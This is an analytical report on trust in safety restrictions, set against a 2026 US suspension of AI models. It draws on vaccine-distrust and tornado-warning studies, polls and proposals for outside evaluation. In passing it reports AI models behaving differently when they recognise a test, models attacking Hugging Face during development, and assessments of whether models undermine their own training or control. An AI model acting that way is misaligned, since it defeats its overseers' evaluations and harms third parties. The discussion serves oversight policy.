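Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured how vaccination changed after the disclosure, using the difference-in-differences method that other researchers used for Parler. They compared districts where a coalition of Islamist parties had won many votes in 2008 with districts where it had won few, because parents in the high-vote districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and believe them. Within each district, they compared children born after the disclosure with children whose parents had probably decided whether to vaccinate before it. Most Pakistani children who receive the polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth, so for that vaccine the comparison group was children born before March 2011. The survey covered 18,795 children under two. The researchers counted a child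 as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the dose recorded on a vaccination card.

Vaccination fell much further where Islamist parties were strong. For each standard deviation of extra support (a measure of how much districts typically differ), the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The shares for measles and for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine each fell by 5.4 points. Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile.

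The damage spread well beyond the vaccine the CIA had used. Parents refused vaccines against other diseases, consulted trained doctors less often when their children were sick, and relied more on traditional birth attendants. Polio cases also rose in the districts with strong Islamist support, though the case data cover only four years.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tested several other explanations:

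- **Earlier trends.** Among children born too early for the disclosure to matter, vaccination rates in the two kinds of district had not been drifting apart.
- **Fewer vaccinators.** Official records show that the number and size of vaccination drives did not change differently across districts, and allowing for them hardly altered the results.
- **Violence.** Attacks on vaccinators began in July 2012, just as the study's sample ended, and the worst-hit region was not in the data. Adding a measure of fighting that involved the Taliban left the estimates unchanged.
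- **Sex of the child.** Rates for girls fell about three points more than rates for boys. This fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls, whereas a shortage of vaccinators should have affected both equally.

These checks make a loss of trust the most likely cause, but they do not separate the effect of the CIA's deception from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. In districts with little Islamist support, vaccination was much the same before and after the disclosure. The decline was also larger where people ignored or distrusted the mainstream media, even though those media had covered the scheme thoroughly. The data on media habits come from 2013, so the disclosure may itself have changed those habits. Still, the pattern suggests the deception did most harm where an organised opponent was ready to exploit it.

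Vaccination rates stayed low for children born in the year after the disclosure, then began to recover among those born after mid-2012. Around that time vaccinators started working with local religious leaders and carrying religious rulings that approved the vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this may explain the recovery, but they did not test it. The damage from other medical scandals has lasted for generations. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research on Tuskegee, Alabama, where doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and on French colonial medicine in Central Africa.

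### Tornado warnings that came to nothing

About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms. The service has no hidden purpose in issuing them, but forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined whether American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 caused more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, after allowing for other factors such as the strength of the tornado and how early the warning came.

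*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect. The study surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and used postcodes to match each person to the local false-alarm ratio over the previous five years. The ratio predicted neither whether people had taken protective action, such as going to a safe part of the house, nor how common they thought false alarms were. On average, people believed warnings were more accurate than they are, and those who do not know that their local warnings are usually wrong have no reason to discount them.

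Simmons and Sutter used an objective outcome but did not observe how people responded to warnings, while Lim and colleagues asked people directly but relied on their memories. Nearly a third of Lim and colleagues' respondents also lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which left few places with accurate warnings for comparison. An earlier survey they cite, by Trainor and colleagues, also found that people misjudged the local false-alarm ratio, but in that survey the actual ratio did predict protective action. False alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, though less than in the fable.

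A warning service cannot solve the problem by warning less. Lim and colleagues cite research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the Weather Service. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms. An AI regulator that waited for certainty would also lose trust after the first disaster it failed to prevent.

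People can also tire of accurate warnings. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts that a phone app sent to civilians. People moved quickly to shelter at first, but responded less as the war went on, and changes in the alerts' accuracy did not explain the decline.

### The 2021 vaccine suspensions

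In March 2021 many European countries stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* counts 17 EU members that had done so by 16 March. Two days later the European Medicines Agency (EMA) declared the vaccine safe and said its benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed within about a week. Critics complained that the suspensions had needlessly damaged public confidence. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines regulator, told the newspaper la Repubblica that the decision to suspend had been political. But the concern about clots had some basis, since a dozen countries soon limited the vaccine to older people and Denmark and Norway never resumed using it.

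Confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine itself fell. In a YouGov poll taken around the time of the suspensions, more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought it unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier polls. A study of Italy found that people switched to the Pfizer vaccine.

The effect on COVID-19 vaccination in general was smaller. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used weekly survey data from more than 35,000 people in the EU. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspensions, then largely fell back. People with high trust in science did not react. Among the rest, roughly the bottom two-thirds of each country by trust, hesitancy rose by over eight points relative to the high-trust group. They mostly gave fear of the vaccine as their reason and seldom mentioned conspiracies.

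The hesitancy people reported in polls did not clearly reduce vaccination. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine and later resumed it with nine that never paused. In the countries that paused, first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine were about half a percentage point lower, and first doses of AstraZeneca were about half a point higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the published figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way for first doses of any vaccine, so the study could have missed a fall as large as the four-point rise in hesitancy. It could also have missed an effect because people in the nine other countries had heard the news too, and because doses were scarce enough that one person's refusal could free a dose for someone else.

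The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine that April for a similar reason. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, which drew on two large online surveys of American adults, reports that people put off by the pause became less willing to take any COVID-19 vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's. The pause had a mixed effect on opinions of the vaccine-safety system, depending on how much people already trusted the health authorities. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people had been rising but levelled off after the pause. This is mildly reassuring, because the hesitant share of that group tends to rise anyway as willing people get vaccinated.

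None of these studies looks separately at people who thought a suspension was political. They measure how the public reacted to a disputed precaution. A sincere precaution that people widely believed to be a pretext might do more harm.

### Three ways to lose compliance

When a deception is exposed, people change their beliefs about the sender's motives. Better evidence about the product does little to restore trust, because people also doubt whoever supplies the evidence. That may be why Pakistani vaccinators turned to religious leaders. Repeated errors don't make people doubt the sender's good intentions, but they make each warning seem less likely to be right, so the remedy is greater accuracy. When experts disagree about a precaution, people have to interpret the disagreement, and in 2021 those who already trusted science hardly changed their minds.

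| AI case | Closest mechanism | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed precaution | The US government has not published its assessment |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Error | One false alarm, from a company that admitted it was unsure |
| Withholding of Claude Mythos Preview | Disputed precaution | British tests supported the claim about its hacking ability |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Exposed deception, in a weak form | Anthropic first cited capacity, not safety, and soon gave its main reason |
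| Fable 5's hidden limits | Exposed deception, in a weak form | The company had disclosed the limits in a long document |
| Ban on Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Disputed precaution | Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason as well |
| Pentagon's supply-chain label | Disputed precaution | The two sides mainly disputed who may set limits |
| OpenAI's block on China, 2024 | None | OpenAI gave no specific safety reason that could fail |
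| Kimi K3.1 Pro; Anthropic's November delay | None so far | Nobody has shown that the stated reasons were false |

No one has proved in any of these cases that a safety restriction was a cover for something else. If internal records like those in the census case emerged, they would expose the June suspension as a deception and might also damage trust in American warnings about other models.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, already treats the June order as an error. He predicts more false alarms and expects foreign customers to look for less erratic suppliers. But one contested case cannot establish an error rate. Outsiders also may never learn whether Fable was dangerous, whereas the Weather Service can check afterwards whether a tornado came.

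### From households to governments and firms

An organisation with its own experts can judge a warning on the evidence, so the sender's past deception should matter less to it. The British AI Security Institute can test a model in a way that a parent in Pakistan could not test a vaccine. This advantage disappears when the sender keeps the evidence secret or the experts have no access to the model. European Commission officials who had to rely on Anthropic's description of Mythos were closer to the parent's position.

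The harm done by distrust also depends on the quality of the alternatives. Italians who avoided AstraZeneca could take a Pfizer vaccine that protected them at least as well, so their distrust did little harm. Pakistani parents who avoided doctors turned to spiritualists and homeopaths. A company that leaves an American developer for an open-weight model usually gets an alternative of intermediate quality. It also moves beyond the reach of future American restrictions, whereas a parent who refuses one vaccine can still be offered the next.

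Governments and firms may also comply without trusting anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have accepted government approval of who may use their most advanced systems, perhaps only to avoid a letter like Anthropic's. Conversely, a government might reject a warning it privately believes, to protect its own AI industry or to gain something in a trade negotiation. The number who complied would therefore be a weaker measure of trust for states than it is for parents.

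The percentages from these studies can't be applied to a ministry's decision about an AI model, because a 14% fall in vaccination is an average over thousands of separate decisions, while a ministry either cuts off a model or keeps it running. But officials answer to voters, who may react much as the people studied did.

The role of the Taliban's propaganda is probably the most transferable finding, because it does not depend on anything particular to medicine. China's commerce ministry already calls American complaints about distillation a pretext, and rival vendors advertise their models as safe from American controls. Either would benefit from being able to point to a proven deception. Their influence so far looks limited, since the traffic data from June show no general move to Chinese models, but in June they could point only to a suspected one.

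Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, observed that the June order affected foreign customers in the same way whatever its motive. They had nothing to comply with, because Anthropic had already switched the models off. Trust matters more when the US government cannot enforce a restriction, for example when it asks an ally to stop running an open-weight model on the ally's own servers. The ally can refuse, just as Pakistani parents could refuse a vaccinator who came to the door.

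## Surveys and controlled experiments on accepting restrictions

Most Europeans already thought the United States might cut them off from its technology before the Fable shutdown in June. *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (longform.social, 2026), which relays a Politico report, describes a survey that the pollsters SWG and Polling Europe presented to members of the European Parliament in March 2026. In the survey, 86% of respondents thought it likely that the US could restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59% called this a "real and concrete risk". Because this concern was already so common, the shutdown could hardly have made many more people worried, though it may have deepened some people's worry.

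### European opinion on dependence

The French polling firm Cluster17 ran an online survey with Politico in the same month, interviewing 6,698 people in France, Italy, Spain, Germany, Poland and Belgium. Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) reports that 84% distrusted American technology companies to handle their personal data responsibly. Even more, 93%, distrusted Chinese companies, although fewer respondents called China a threat to Europe (29%) than called the United States one (36%). Opinion on European companies was evenly split. The interviews took place during the American and Israeli military operation against Iran, which two-thirds of respondents opposed, so the war may account for some of the hostility to the United States.

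People who don't trust a company with their data may still believe its claim that a model is dangerous. The Cluster17 survey is therefore better evidence of general distrust than of how Europeans would respond to a particular safety claim.

Cluster17 also asked whether Europe should become more self-reliant "even if that comes at a higher economic cost", and 87% agreed. Support was lower when pollsters asked people about their own money. In one of the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, 58% said they would switch to an EU provider at a higher cost, according to Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026).

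It was lower still when people had to rank their priorities. For its *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), YouGov asked 5,355 adults in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland in April to choose up to two things that mattered most when they picked a technology provider. Between 40% and 45% in each country chose price, and similar shares chose quality. The share who chose having a provider based in the EU or an allied country ranged from only 4% in Spain to 14% in Germany.

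These answers are less contradictory than they look. Respondents could agree that Europe should pay more for independence without giving anything up, while YouGov asked people to give up something else they wanted. But YouGov may have understated the concern. In its next question, it told people to assume that all providers follow EU rules, and between 52% and 67% in each country then wanted a free choice of provider wherever it was based. That assumption removes one of the main reasons to avoid a foreign supplier, and the question did not mention cutoffs. YouGov's table names no sponsor, which matters for a question worded this way.

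Many people also want independence without expecting to get it. In another YouGov poll of five EU countries, almost two-thirds backed replacing American technology. Tech Policy Press's *Almost two thirds of Europeans back replacing US tech, poll finds* reports that 41% thought this unrealistic and 40% realistic. The share who thought it unrealistic was highest in Germany, at 51%.

### Before and after June in Europe

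The Eurobarometer interviews took place in February and March, before Fable was shut down, so the results do not reflect reactions to the shutdown. The Commission announced the results on 17 June, five days after the shutdown, in *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026).

Later surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether opinion changed. In August, TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reported that three in four European businesses feared an American "kill switch" as much as a ransomware attack. This doesn't show how much they feared either one, since a firm that hardly worries about ransomware could truthfully agree. In December, Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reported a result that Cluster17 had already found in March.

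Companies that sell European alternatives also commission surveys. Proton, the Swiss email company, found that four in five European consumers now consider whether a business uses European technology when deciding whom to buy from, according to TechSpot's *Many Europeans would avoid companies that rely on US tech firms* (2026). Consumers may consider this and still buy from a business that doesn't, and Proton gains if businesses believe their customers care about it.

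### American opinion on who should decide

Americans lost access to Fable too, but most paid little attention. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while the models were still offline, and asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) adds that Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, and that Democrats preferred it too.

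When asked about such disputes in general, 49% of respondents wanted the government to have the final say and 15% wanted the companies to have it. This seems to conflict with a poll taken in February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would require companies to give the military full access.

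One explanation is that many people side with whoever wants the tighter limit. In February that was Anthropic, and in June it was the government. The two polls used different samples and wording, so this is a guess, but it fits other results. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the shutdown. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the poll, found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The wording favored standards, because that option mentioned preventing bioweapons and the alternative placed all responsibility on users. Still, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

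If this explanation is right, a government that restricts a model can expect public support at home whether or not its reason is sincere. Verasight found that 81% of Americans would let the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". Respondents were asked to assume a finding of risk, which is what the two sides disagreed about in June, so someone who suspected a pretext could consistently say yes.

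Americans are more suspicious of companies' motives. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed, only 9% of respondents thought these were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% were unsure. The option for mixed motives avoided the distortion that either-or questions cause. Anthropic got a similar result in late 2025 when it surveyed 51,993 Americans online, using respondents from YouGov. Only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). A company has little reason to invent a figure so unflattering to its own industry.

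No decision-maker is widely trusted on AI. In ITIF's survey on whom people trusted with AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%. The military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% of respondents were not sure. Independent review has far more support when it supplements someone else's decision. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted outside evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans.

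American support for regulation looks much the same before and after the June order. The table also draws on the Annenberg Public Policy Center, YouGov's poll for The Economist (2026), and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Anthropic | AI needs regulation | 71% |
| Feb–March 2026 | Annenberg | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
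| 13–15 June 2026 | YouGov | The government needs to regulate AI | 68% |
| 18–19 June 2026 | Verasight | Outside evaluators should review powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | AI companies should face independent safety standards | 86% |

The questions differ too much to measure small changes, but a large backlash against safety rules would probably have shown up.

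Support for export controls, the tool the government used, also appears to have survived. Just before the shutdown, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in an AI Policy Institute poll backed controls on AI software and hardware. Afterwards, on 18 June, the institute asked 1,023 likely voters about export controls (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026). *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats supported a bill on congressional oversight of chip and technology exports. But that bill is about "countries of concern", and neither result shows what voters think of cutting off Britain.

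### Experiments on sponsors and alternatives

Unlike an ordinary poll, an experiment can separate the effect of a decision from the effect of who made it, by showing randomly chosen groups versions of a question that differ in one detail. Verasight's June survey included such a test, although it concerned company ownership, not a restriction on a model. All respondents read about a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Of these, 841 read that the sponsor was Senator Bernie Sanders, a well-known left-winger, and the other 849 read that it was "a Senator".

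| Support for the bill | Unnamed senator | Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

The overall difference of five points could be chance, because the margin of error is slightly more than five points after allowing for Verasight's weighting. The 11-point drop among Republicans is more convincing, because their margin would be roughly ten points if they made up about a third of each group.

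Both groups read the same proposal, so Sanders's name alone probably reduced Republican support. Republicans may have inferred a motive from the name, but they could also tell from it which party the idea came from. A test that attributed an AI shutdown to the Trump administration in one version and to an unnamed government in the other would have the same ambiguity. To isolate the effect of motive, researchers would have to keep the government the same and vary what people learn about its reasons. For example, one group could read that officials acted after a jailbreak, and the other could read the same account with an added sentence about an earlier quarrel with the developer. With weighting like Verasight's, such a test would need about 4,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

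Support for a restriction can depend more on the alternative offered than on who sponsors the restriction. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether to ban a local data centre. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative came with safeguards. A shutdown will therefore tend to get more support when officials compare it with doing nothing than when a developer compares it with a repair. In June the government could point to a model with a known jailbreak, and two weeks later Anthropic could point to a new classifier as the repair.

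### Agreement, fairness and compliance

People can agree with a restriction, think it fair, or comply with the next one without doing the other two. Anthropic disagreed with the June order and objected to how the government had made it, but complied. The European Commission came closer to agreeing, but did not want the measures to discriminate against partners. A firm could also agree with a restriction and think it fair, but still keep running a downloaded copy of the model because its products depend on it.

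Most of the polls measure agreement, usually with a general policy. Verasight's question about who should have the final say comes closer to measuring legitimacy, because it concerns which body has the right to decide. It doesn't cover whether that body gave people a hearing or treated similar companies alike. The polls do not measure compliance with a later restriction. At most, they record what people say they would do, as Eurobarometer did about switching providers.

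Field evidence gives good reason not to treat survey answers as forecasts of behavior. After the AstraZeneca suspensions, more Europeans said they were unlikely to get vaccinated, but vaccination did not clearly fall. In Pakistan, it did fall after the CIA's deception became public. A poll taken during a controversy can't show whether a change in attitude will last long enough to change behavior.

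Intentions and behavior also differ in technology. Many Europeans say they would pay more for independence, yet Anthropic's sales kept growing after the shutdown, and low prices seem to have drawn many developers to Chinese models. Answers to the YouGov question about priorities match that behavior better than responses to the broad statements do. But the poll respondents and the buyers are partly different people, since most respondents never choose an AI supplier for a company.

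### Why ministries and firms may act differently

A company's purchasing staff have to consider contracts, performance and the cost of rebuilding products, whatever they or their customers think of the US government. Only 9% of Germans in Cluster17's survey trusted American technology companies with their data. Yet German firms depend heavily on American digital infrastructure, according to European Cloud (2026), which cites a July survey of 5,600 firms by the ifo Institute, an economic research body. Most of those firms probably signed their contracts years ago and would find it expensive to leave.

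Governments can depart from public opinion in either direction. In Cluster17's survey, Poles were by far the friendliest to the United States, with 58% calling it an ally or partner and 38% trusting its technology companies. Yet the Polish government had protested in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI rule put Poland in the middle tier. The government was defending access to chips, and few voters would have had a view on that. A ministry may also have test results or intelligence that the public has not seen, and it must consider how Washington could respond.

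Public opinion matters more once a politician takes up the issue. European Cloud reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the June shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. A candidate who wins after saying this may find it harder to switch off a model at Washington's request, even if his own experts think the danger is real.

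## Proposals for making safety restrictions checkable

An ally's leader could act on an American warning more easily if someone outside the US government had confirmed it. Several proposals would make such confirmation possible. A useful test of each is whether an official or company acting on a pretext would find it harder to satisfy than a sincere one would. Some proposals fail this test but are still worth having because they reduce the harm a restriction does to bystanders.

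### Published thresholds

If a government publishes the threshold above which it may restrict a model, an official with a grudge against one developer must either restrict comparable models too or explain why they treated that developer differently. The threshold in the June executive order is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has been singled out. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles let the AI Office demand documents, test general-purpose models and bring in independent experts.

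Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would address four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

These numbers would be hard to manipulate to target one company, but they measure a model's size, not its danger. A government can use them to decide which models it should test, but the threshold for which models it may restrict would have to be based on abilities, such as taking over a simulated company network in more than half of attempts.

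Ability thresholds are easier to game. A developer can test its own model half-heartedly, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Even when everyone is honest, it can be difficult to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Officials can also cheat by choosing the test on which a disfavoured company's model looks most dangerous, so they should have to choose the test before anyone knows which model will cross the threshold.

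METR, an outside evaluator, has already applied the same procedure to four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. No Chinese developer took part.

### A law, written reasons and a power to block

Froman argues that without a law on AI, the US government can act only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls and supply-chain designations. A law could require officials to explain in writing, within days, what the danger is, which milder options they considered and why they did not restrict other models.

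An official who has committed to a reason in writing cannot easily switch to another once the company has dealt with the first, though an official determined to lie can still do so, as the census case showed. Written reasons would have helped in June, when officials disagreed about what Anthropic had to do.

Amodei asked for a law of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, shortly before the June shutdown. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. A qualified third party would test each large model for the four dangers, and the government could block or deter its deployment if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wants the government's power limited to those dangers, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".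 Anthropic's framework adds fines that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In November, Amodei went further, calling for legislation to cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of progress. According to Nolan, the proposals include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. A British MP asked whether ministers had talked to Washington about a US power to halt AI development temporarily. The reply, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned regular talks on AI but not whether they had covered this power.

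The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned after the June order that export controls had become a standing tool that any administration could use against a company it found inconvenient. The power created by a new law could be misused in the same way. A president who controls the testing agency can appoint people who will find a danger whether or not one exists, and "automated AI research" might describe almost any model that writes good code. Limiting the power to four dangers would at least make it harder to use against a company for refusing military work.

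But the government already exercises a blocking power with few of these safeguards. A law would improve matters only if it replaced the is-informed letter for AI models, because officials with a pretext would otherwise use the letter instead of the law's more careful procedure.

The proposal also arouses suspicion because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai think Amodei's warnings also help build market confidence in the company. They may be right, but a power to block models would apply to Anthropic's own products, and the company has already lost a model to a government order. Legislators can judge the proposal by checking who its text would burden.

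Time pressure is a practical weakness of any approval before release. The R Street Institute reports that the president dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders objected, and the final order allowed 30 days. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that such reviews could easily be rushed (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She would instead assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company had released them. A fixed schedule would also prevent an official with a grudge from choosing the date.

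A law can also give the evaluator too little power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would not stop any releases. The institute thought that, with only about five frontier developers to test, government testers might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

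### Notice, expiry and appeal

Advance notice is useful because it gives hospitals and deployers time to switch to an alternative, but it does little to expose a pretext. Someone who wants to extract a concession will readily announce a cutoff a week ahead, because the threat alone may be enough to get it. Notice can also be dangerous, since attackers who hear that a flaw will soon be closed have a reason to hurry.

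A staged shutdown reveals somewhat more about officials' motives. Officials worried about hacking can first block requests that might involve hacking, then new accounts, and the whole model only if those steps fail. Officials who want to hurt the company would rather begin with whatever earns it the most money. Staging requires the developer to have built the switches beforehand, and it will not work if the jailbreak disguises dangerous requests as ordinary ones.

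An expiry date constrains a coercive official more than a sincere one, because the official loses leverage on a known day unless they can justify extending the order. Stated conditions for lifting the order have a similar effect if they concern the danger and someone other than the official can test whether the company has met them. A security agency might discover a second flaw just before the order expires, so the law could allow an extension for new evidence but not for a repetition of the old. A developer might also stall until the order expires, which a judge could discourage by adding any days the company wasted.

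An appeal forces officials to defend their evidence before someone they did not choose. If a restriction is urgent, the appeal has to come within days after it takes effect, before a judge who is allowed to read classified files. A company that depends on government contracts may still prefer not to appeal. Foreign customers are usually worse off because they rarely have standing to complain. The law could let a foreign government appeal on their behalf, though Congress would be reluctant to allow this.

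### Assessors inside the companies

When publishing the evidence would help attackers, the usual answer is confidential review, in which outsiders see the evidence but publish only their conclusions. Developers began to allow such reviews on a larger scale in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making a company's promises verifiable and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit, had started work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions,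 but it can require redactions.

Those redactions almost immediately affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Withholding such information protects both the public and Anthropic's lead, so it is as hard for readers to judge the motive for the redactions as it is to judge the motive for a restriction.

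OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their terms:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their own training or control | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
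| Openness about limits | May publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work | Will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as essential to the agreement.

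Critics compared the scheme with a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the assessors were credible and the work valuable, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

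Both schemes still improve on recent practice. METR (2026) reports that when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. Embedded staff can also see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's models attacking the company Hugging Face during development, long before any final test.

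The harshest criticism concerns independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. An auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. People who went into this work because they fear AI may also examine a claim that a model is safe more closely than a claim that it is dangerous. To expose a developer that exaggerates danger for publicity, the team should therefore include someone who doubts claims of danger.

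A developer would struggle to keep up a pretence for months in front of six well-informed outsiders. The outsiders would be much less able to expose a government's pretext. METR staff at Anthropic in June could have tested Amazon's jailbreak within hours, but they could not have seen the intelligence about China or asked Lutnick when he first considered a restriction.

### Would a foreign government be satisfied?

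The House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee has already asked Anthropic for METR's report without the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the danger of publication was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Anthropic could reasonably fear a leak from a committee of politicians. But Byrne's request shows that a friendly parliament does not consider an American evaluator's word enough, at least when the developer chose the evaluator and edited the report.

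The UK AI Security Institute would be more convincing to the British government, which employs its staff. It can also work quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski date its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI to 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. But the institute depends on developers' consent. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. In December, a British minister told Parliament that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both statements can be true, because a developer may submit one model and withhold the next. Developers will be most tempted to refuse when they expect an awkward result.

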